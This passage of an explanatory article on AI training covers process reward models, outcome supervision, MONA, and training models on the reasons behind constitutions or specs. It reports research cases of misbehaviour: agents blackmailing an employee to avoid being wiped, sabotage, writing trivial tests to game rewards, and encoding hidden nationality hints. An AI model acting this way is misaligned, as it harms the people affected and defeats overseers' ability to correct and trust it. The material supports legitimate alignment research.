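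*Outcome supervision* trains a model on a judgment of the final answer only, so this solution earns full marks. *Process supervision* trains it on a judgment of each step that led to the answer, so step 2 counts against the solution. The difference matters on new problems, because a model that has learned this arithmetic will answer 62 if asked only how many eggs six boxes hold.

### From step labels to a score

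A reward model can learn from either kind of judgment. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact formulas for both. For a question q and a solution x, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct:

p = ORM(q, x).

A *process reward model* estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it:

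p_t = PRM([q, x₁, …, x_(t−1)], x_t).

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote with one step per line. People marked the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one, so step 3 of the egg solution would get no label. The process reward model is a language model that reads a solution and learns to predict the label after each step.

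To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. If one solution's steps score 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99, and another's four steps all score 0.80, the first has the higher average (0.82 versus 0.80) but the lower product (0.29 versus 0.41). Lightman and colleagues use the product, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows how misleading an average can be. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable, 99 will be correct on average, but all 100 will be correct only 37% of the time.

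The product slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this but hardly changed the results, solving 77.6% of test problems compared with 78.2% for the product.

### What a step label contains

A ten-step solution may have its first mistake at any of the ten steps, or have no mistake at all. Identifying which of these eleven cases applies gives up to about 3.5 bits of information, while a right-or-wrong verdict on the whole solution gives at most one. The extra information shows which step is wrong, but not why.

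Suppose the rater in the rice example goes through answer B sentence by sentence and marks the sentence that cites the journal article. This step label is a finer verdict, but it gives only part of her reason. It lets a learner rule out that she disliked the opening or the length, but it doesn't show whether she objects to invented sources or to journal citations.

This matters less in mathematics, where people mostly agree on what makes a step wrong. Even there, the criteria are in the labellers' instructions and not in the labels. For example, Lightman and colleagues' labellers gave false steps and unreasonable steps the same negative mark.

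Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate them automatically instead. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the correct answer becomes the step's label, called a *Monte Carlo* label. If a model continues eight times from the wrong step "6 × 12 = 62" and corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer in three attempts, the step gets 0.375. A stronger model might correct it every time, and the same step would get 1. A correct step can also get a low label if the next one is hard.

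Nobody judges the steps in this method, so the labels contain no human criteria beyond the answer key and are a form of outcome supervision applied to each step.

Step labels apply to the work of the *solver*, the model that answers the question, whereas the Qwen team graded a *judge's* reasons for its verdict. A process reward model is also a judge, and it could mark every step of a solver's work correctly for reasons that nobody has checked.

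### Similar answers, fewer faulty derivations

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one solver to imitate human-written solutions. They gave a second solver five worked examples, then trained it repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each solver wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Raters then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each system for faulty steps.

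| Solver's training | Selection | Wrong final answer (%) | Faulty steps among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Correct answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Correct answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two solvers gave about the same number of wrong final answers, but the one trained on correct answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty steps. In one solution, it correctly multiplied six face masks a day by two days, but gave the reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

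The step figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. For instance, the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. Besides being judged on different things, the solvers were trained on different amounts of human data. One solver learned from hundreds of words or symbols of human reasoning per problem, while the other needed only the final answer.

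The rows with the same solver but different reward models give a more direct comparison of step labels and outcome labels, and the difference is small. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps by itself. Its step-by-step predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps lead to good outcomes more often than they do in mathematics.

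They also tested the solvers on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Every solver got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

### More labels and newer exams

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, the full range of MATH problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They kept the solver fixed and tested how well each reward model chose among its solutions. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. Its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number grew, a mild case of overoptimization, while the process reward model did not.

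The two had different training data, however. The outcome reward model learned from roughly ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while people had mostly labelled wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of people. Three reward models trained on the same solutions but with different labels:

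- whether the final answer matched the answer key
- whether the large model accepted every step
- which steps the large model accepted, up to the first mistake

Labels for individual steps worked best at every amount of data, and the answer key worked worst. The answer key did worse than the large model's overall verdict because it accepts solutions like the one about eggs, which reach the right answer through a wrong step. The overall verdict and the step labels came from the same judge and differed only in whether they located the error. The better results from step labels are therefore good evidence that locating the error helps, although the labels came from a model and the test problems were similar to the training problems.

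The large reward models were also tested on less familiar material. The 234 questions came from the AMC mathematics contests in the US and from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high-school students take for college credit. The exams came out after the solver's training data had been collected. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model (%) | Process reward model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
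|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The outcome reward model did worse than a simple majority vote on all three AP exams, while the process reward model beat the vote on those exams and on the AMC. The process model's lead over the outcome model was smallest on the AMC, whose problems probably most resemble those in MATH. We would expect this if step labels had taught the process model something more general. But its lead in calculus is only eight questions, and the two large models compared here were trained on different data, so the step labels may not be the only cause.

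A process reward model can also accept a plausible mistake. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves one back. The reward model accepted the solver's count of five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either.

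### Are outcomes harder to learn from?

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in 2025, learned directly from outcomes. Besides the cost of labels, process supervision has practical drawbacks in this kind of training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is a learned judge, so a solver can exploit its errors, which is harder to do with a program that checks answers. Steps are also unusually clear in mathematics, whereas when an agent is searching the web or operating a computer, it is often unclear whether an action was right until the task ends.

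Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cite R1 among the reasons to doubt that step labels have a fundamental advantage. In their model, every step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total over H steps. It looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. The error in its estimate of how well a new policy will do is then at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

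Here n is the number of solutions in the data, N is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, or how much more often the new policy takes any given action in any given situation than the policy that produced the data did.

C can compare individual steps instead of whole solutions. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the data come from choosing at random. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices produces that sequence about a million times as often as it occurs in the data, but makes each individual choice only twice as often. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2, and outcome data are nearly as good as step data.

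For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, which records every earlier choice. C then rises to a million again, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for the usual word-by-word setup. The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome. The egg solution got full marks despite two wrong steps, so step rewards that penalized both errors could not add up to its outcome. The theorem is about learning to get good outcomes and does not guarantee sound steps.

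Emadi studies a setting outside the theorem's conditions and reaches the opposite conclusion. If each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by a factor of η, the final outcome's evidence about step t shrinks in proportion to η^(H − t). With η at 0.85, only 4% of it remains after 20 steps. In his example, factory inspectors with 10,000 test items could use final results to evaluate steps up to about 47 from the end. Beyond that, the number of items needed grows exponentially. Sampling several continuations helps only a little if they tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as ten independent ones.

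Jia and colleagues also prove that Monte Carlo labels can mislead training if a developer uses them as rewards directly. Suppose a solver has a 0.7 chance of success before it starts and can take either of two routes:

| Route | Chance of success after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

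Route A always succeeds, but rewarding each step according to the chance of eventual success at that point favours route B, because B looks promising for longer. Rewarding each step for how much it changes that chance favours A. This works in general because the changes add up to the final chance minus the starting one.

### When judges learn to check steps from outcomes

A judge may not need step labels to learn to find errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues trained judges to read a solution, reason about it, label every step and then predict whether the final answer was correct. Only that prediction affected the reward.

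They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. After training on 3,200 solutions, one small Qwen model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The score of a related model, which does not reason at length by default, rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When the second model had to give its labels without writing any reasoning, it gained less than a point.

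Fan and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Given what the judge can tell before it starts to reason, the information about the steps in its written reasoning is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome) − (uncertainty from the judge's errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known).

If the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, the first term is 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines the outcome, so the third term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the third term were 0.5 bits, this minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

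The gains were smaller for agents' work, where steps and outcomes are less closely connected because an agent can fail by never taking a necessary action. The judge that improved most on ProcessBench found the first error in 49.1% of agents' attempts, up from 43.7%.

Outcome training can also make step checking worse. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it found a shortcut for recognizing that a solution was wrong without finding the error. A version of the same model that had first learned from R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and then levelled off. This is another case where the model's prior determines which of two ways of predicting outcomes it learns.

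The Qwen team found that verdict-only training made a judge's reasons worse, which seems to conflict with the gains here. Both kinds of judge choose between two verdicts, so guessing doesn't explain the difference. It might instead come from how reasons connect to verdicts. A mathematical answer usually depends on its steps, whereas someone may prefer an answer for any of many different qualities.

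### Harder problems and unfamiliar tasks

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier work in which process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Fan and colleagues collected ProcessBench scores that suggest the source of the labels matters. The table shows their best outcome-trained judge and two process reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Difficulty increases from left to right.

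| Judge's labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Monte Carlo step labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Outcomes only, with written reasoning | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

On grade-school problems, Monte Carlo labels were almost as good as human ones, but on the hardest problems the judge trained on Monte Carlo labels found hardly any errors. The two 7-billion-parameter judges learned from different solutions and different labels, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. The outcome-trained judge is a newer model that already scored 59.4 on the hardest set before this training. Its results show that a judge can find errors in solutions to hard problems without human step labels, but they don't show that training on outcomes works better than training on step labels.

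Deng, Liu and colleagues tested transfer between tasks in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (October 2026). Their step labels come from inside a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. They label a step as more reliable when the model concentrates its choice on those few subnetworks and does so evenly throughout the step. A separate process reward model learns to predict these labels from the text. At test time, a solver rewrites its work from the lowest-scoring step onwards.

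They used two mathematics tasks, a general-knowledge test and a programming test. For each, they trained a reward model without that task's data and tried it on the task with three solvers. The reward model helped in all 12 cases, by an average of 1.98 points. The gains averaged 2.53 points on each mathematics task, 1.97 on programming and 0.87 on general knowledge. When they left out a mathematics task, the training data may still have included similar problems. They also did not compare the results with those of a reward model trained on outcomes. No person judged any step, so what transferred was a general sign of a weak step rather than an overseer's criterion.

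### Approving a step on its merits

There is also a safety argument for process supervision that does not depend on accuracy. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction. It could raise its reward by gradually shifting what users want towards things that are easier to provide. If users instead judge each action on its own, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it.

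Step rewards alone do not achieve this, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it. A step can then pay off by making later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. In ordinary training, the best action at step i maximizes

rᵢ + the expected sum of later rewards,

where rᵢ is the step's immediate reward. In MONA, it maximizes

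rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, her own estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The solver can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to her.

In one experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both versions were trained with the same rewards, so the difference came from how training used them.

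In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but learned to hint at it by describing the same finances more or less favourably. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

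The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval, the hints about nationality returned. Monte Carlo step labels work in much the same way, so they would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes MONA as coming closer to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on achieved outcomes.

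The drawback is that the solver cannot learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but was brilliant. An overseer judging the move itself instead of the game's result would have marked it down. Lightman and colleagues found no such drawback in mathematics, where process supervision improved performance, but their labellers could check every step and knew the final answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they considered those systems' mistakes limited enough to handle by monitoring.

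MONA also doesn't prevent a single bad step that the overseer approves. Without any planning, a model could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the stored answers. A rater who never looks up plausible titles would approve the sentence that cites an invented article. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately.

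## Training a model on the reasons behind its rules

An overseer who marks a step as bad leaves the model to work out what was wrong with it. A developer can instead write down how a model should behave and why, then train the model on that text. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish such a document, called a *model spec* or a *constitution*. These documents are far longer than the lists of principles that Inverse Constitutional AI recovers from verdicts.

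Developers have to decide how much of the document should be rules and how much explanation. OpenAI's Model Spec covers both background values and explicit rules, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that rules can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", whereas judgment can adapt to new situations.

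In the rice example, a developer could write the rule "do not cite a journal article that you cannot find". A model that had learned only this rule might still invent an agency page. If the developer also explained that readers use a source to check the answer, the model could infer that inventing an agency page is just as bad. In 2026, several groups tested whether training on such explanations changes what models do.

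### An agent with a chance to blackmail someone

Many of these tests use scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which gave AI agents a goal and an opportunity to protect it by causing harm. In one, an agent that handles a company's email is told to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The agent can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair.

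*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

They trace this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from internet text and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. The model did misbehave more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, the network's prior again determined its behavior where human judgments gave no guidance.

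### From refusals to reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the harmful option, and trained it on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by their score from the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary training worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios. If so, this was a failure of verdict training out of distribution.

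They then changed how the model wrote the responses. The best set of added instructions told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, to object openly to unjust rules and to leave the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. Misconduct fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 responses, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

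The model refused to misbehave in both datasets, but its reasoning differed. In a response written without the extra instructions, an agent that inspects fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly weighs its own goals, then adds that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a response written with the extra instructions, an agent that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, plans to document the problem, and decides to object through proper channels.

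The third dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The model has no action to take and explains what it would consider. In one example, a power company's security architect wants to let software cut off more of the grid without human approval. The model declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests speeding up the approval process instead.

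| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, any response without misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

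Training on the advice data matched the best result from the look-alike scenarios with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on either set of look-alike scenarios. This broader improvement is stronger evidence of generalization than the low misconduct rate after training on near copies of the test.

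A production model shows a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the look-alike scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### How much came from better responses

Claude produced the advice data in stages. It wrote a dilemma, revised it, and answered it with a relevant part of the constitution in its instructions. It then read the whole conversation and that part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. The misconduct rate was 2% when Claude skipped revising the dilemmas, which is within the margin of error of the full method's rate, and 19% when it skipped the final rewrite of the answers.

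Advice about ethical dilemmas did little by itself, even when the model had the constitution available as it answered. Rewriting the answers made almost all the difference, but it may have done so by giving better reasons, recommending better actions, or simply making the answers clearer and more thorough. Kutasov and colleagues describe the result as showing that reasons matter more than actions, but they did not test good recommendations with the reasons removed.

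The look-alike scenarios have a similar problem, because the instructions to be open and defer to people also affect what an agent does after it refuses. Unlike an agent that merely declines, one that documents and reports a problem demonstrates an alternative to sabotage. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions fixed and change only the reasons.

Some changes that added no reasons also helped. Misconduct fell further when the training data included an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses, presumably because the model learned to behave well despite it. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers gave the model tools it did not need and varied its instructions more. Its behaviour on the tests then improved faster, even though the users' requests were the same. Variety in the training data can therefore improve generalization without any explanation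 of the rules.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution before teaching them to hold conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution or described an AI that followed it. It also wrote stories that narrated an AI character's reasons as well as its actions.

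A large set of these documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because these models had not received Claude's full safety training. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and none were written to resemble the tests. The researchers do not know whether these subjects mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

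A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often. This correlation is encouraging, but it does not show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

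When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, the models learned the constitution's contents less well. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually acquire facts from documents, whereas conversations mainly train them to use knowledge they already have.

### The same cheeses for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in a more controlled setting. They taught models the reasons for the desired behaviour during *midtraining*, the stage after a model learns from general text and before it learns from examples of that behaviour.

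The simplest experiment used two models, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a set of preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model was first trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. Both were then trained on the same conversations about cheese.

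The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The effect was stronger when a model was trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations than when it was trained only on the documents.

This experiment avoids most of the problems with the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*. Like Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiment, it keeps the examples the same and changes only the reasons, so better responses or more text cannot explain why the models moved in different directions.

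The documents could still have worked by themselves, however. A model that reads a lot about American culture may become more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated how much more the cheese conversations changed a model that had read the documents than one that had not:

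(both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither).

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 35% with the cheese conversations alone, 45% with the documents alone, and 60% with both. Adding the documents raises the rate by 25 points when the model is also trained on the cheese conversations and by 15 points when it isn't, so the extra effect of combining them is 10 points. If the two effects simply added together, the extra effect would be zero.

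The reproduction covered six models, each tested with both sets of documents. Of the twelve extra effects, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American culture, 16 points, but none for affordability. Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. The reproduction used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so it may have missed real effects. Still, even in this simple case, explaining a preference does not reliably determine how a model will generalize from it.

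### Comparing with deliberative alignment

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining in a scenario where an email agent discovers it may be replaced. They wrote a model spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends might not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about this spec, then on ordinary conversations consistent with it.

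The main comparison was with *deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024. A model receives the relevant rules with a request and reasons about how they apply before it answers. The developer keeps the responses that follow the rules and deletes the rules from the prompts. Training on the remaining prompts and responses teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them when they are not in the prompt. A second stage uses reinforcement learning with a judge that is given the rules.

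Li and colleagues based their comparison on the first stage alone, so the full method might have done better. They trained both arms on the same conversations with written reasoning, but trained only one on the documents beforehand. Baines and colleagues later reran the tests on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, tested again | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, tested again |
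|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The large reduction in misconduct on Qwen2.5 remained, but the smaller one on Qwen3 shrank from seven percentage points to about three. Baines and colleagues also trained their own Qwen2.5 models and got similar results, with misconduct rates of 6% after training on both the documents and the conversations and 44% after training on the conversations alone.

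The arm with documents had 41 million more tokens of training text, and that text dealt with the same temptation as the test. This would have given it an information advantage even if explanations were no better than instructions. One of the researchers also said in a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that these models had already been trained to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. Normally the documents come first, as they did for the cheese models, so the most striking reductions in misconduct came from a different order of training.

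More examples could also make up for the missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen3 trained on the documents needed about a tenth as many conversations with written reasoning to do as well as Qwen3 trained without them. With enough conversations, however, misconduct fell close to zero with or without the documents, so the test cannot show whether explanations still help when a developer has plenty of data.

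Models trained on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning did better than models trained on conversations with written reasoning but not on the documents. A developer could therefore teach a model the reasons for its rules without directly training its private reasoning. Some researchers want to avoid such training because it might make the reasoning less informative for monitoring.

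### Explanations or more detailed rules

To test whether explanations work better than rules, Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The models trained on equal amounts of text about each version, then on equal numbers of conversation tokens.

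Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the bare rules. Detailed rules might help by covering more cases, while explanations might help a model handle cases that no rule covers. The two versions differed most clearly in how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify something harmful.

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
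| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This comparison is fairer than the one with deliberative alignment because the two longer specs control for the amount of text. It suggests that knowing what a rule is for makes it harder for a model to find a convenient loophole. On Qwen3, though, the difference between subrules and explanations was only two points.

A later experiment found hardly any benefit from training on reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included being honest, avoiding harm and supporting America. One constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third justified the other four rules as ways to support America. For example, it told the model to avoid harm on the grounds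 that America's lead in AI depends on people trusting American AI.

The models learned these reasons well enough to give them when asked about their choices. On the agentic misconduct test, the model with value-based reasons misbehaved about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two misbehaved somewhat more often. Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests written as mathematics problems. The three models became about equally harmful and argued about equally often that their rules did not apply.

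The two experiments put models under different pressure, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the drop in reinterpreted rules that Li and colleagues found. Li and colleagues tested models after training that supported the spec. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the rules, which may override even a well-understood reason. Their value-based reason was also strange, because someone who avoids harm only to protect a country's reputation might see little wrong with harm that nobody will hear about. Each constitution had only one training run, so small differences are hard to detect.

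### When later examples conflict with the documents

A developer's examples will sometimes contradict her stated reasons, because raters make mistakes and automatic rewards have loopholes. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read about clerks who follow a charter by choosing the qualified crew that has had the fewest jobs. Others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both rules lead to the same choice.

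On new assignments where the two rules conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter.

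Those 164 assignments were the only ones that distinguished the two rules, and all of them favoured profit, so the lesson was less fragile than it sounds. Suppose a charter-follower would choose the cheapest crew in each of these cases 5% of the time and a profit-seeker 95% of the time. Each assignment then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 19, and all 164 together multiply them by more than 10²⁰⁹. No reasonable prior would outweigh that. A model that treated the documents as evidence about what its developer wanted should probably have switched to the profit rule too.

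Mixed evidence is a fairer test. Both of the motives that models had learned from documents still weakened when a tenth of the assignments favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. In the email-agent tests, replacing 2% of the conversations that followed the spec with badly behaved ones raised Qwen2.5's misconduct from 6% to 31%. With the same replacement but without the documents, misconduct was 65%. The documents therefore gave substantial protection, but a few bad examples undid much of their benefit.

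Baines and colleagues also trained models on examples of five of the charter's rules and tested them on two others that appeared only in the documents. The largest model followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been given documents about the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

However, this experiment provides little evidence about explanations. The documents presented obeying the charter as the clerk's purpose and did not explain its rules by a further aim, such as sharing work fairly. A clerk who knew only that she should follow the charter could not work out a forgotten rule from the ones she remembered.

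### Whether the effect lasts through further training

Models usually go through much more training after they learn from such documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions previously trained on the constitution documents started with better behaviour and kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so it was not a hard test of whether the documents' effect would last.

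In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less favourable result. The researchers trained one model on about 340 million tokens of fiction, articles and other text about AI systems that behaved well, and another on a similar amount about systems that behaved badly. The documents included the systems' reasons for their choices. The researchers then trained both models, each about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

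The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions like the scenarios they had read about. They scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversation, and in some cases both beat a model that had read neither set. On tasks for agents, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

The text about bad behaviour serves as a control. If it helps as much as text about good behaviour, the benefit cannot come from the good examples or the reasons for them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may simply have made the subject more prominent to the model. But the documents were stories about AI systems in general. They did not explain the rules this model was supposed to follow, and no later safety training built on them. The result is therefore better evidence against training on such stories than against explaining a spec.

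An earlier Anthropic experiment did find effects in opposite directions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents that discussed whether Claude games its rewards but never showed it doing so. Training a small Claude model on documents saying that Claude games its rewards raised the rate of such behaviour from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training it on documents saying the opposite lowered the rate to 2.9%. After more realistic training, the remaining effects were much weaker.

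The later training method may also matter. In the world of trading crews, Baines and colleagues found that the documents raised charter-following by 34% in one model that then learned from example answers. The gain was only 8% when the model instead learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded whatever rule the model found easiest to apply, and the profit rule only requires comparing prices.

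### A similar recipe on Gemini

The closest replication outside Anthropic is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about an AI with certain good traits, on conversations that displayed those traits, or on both. Like Anthropic's conversations, these mostly gave advice on difficult questions.

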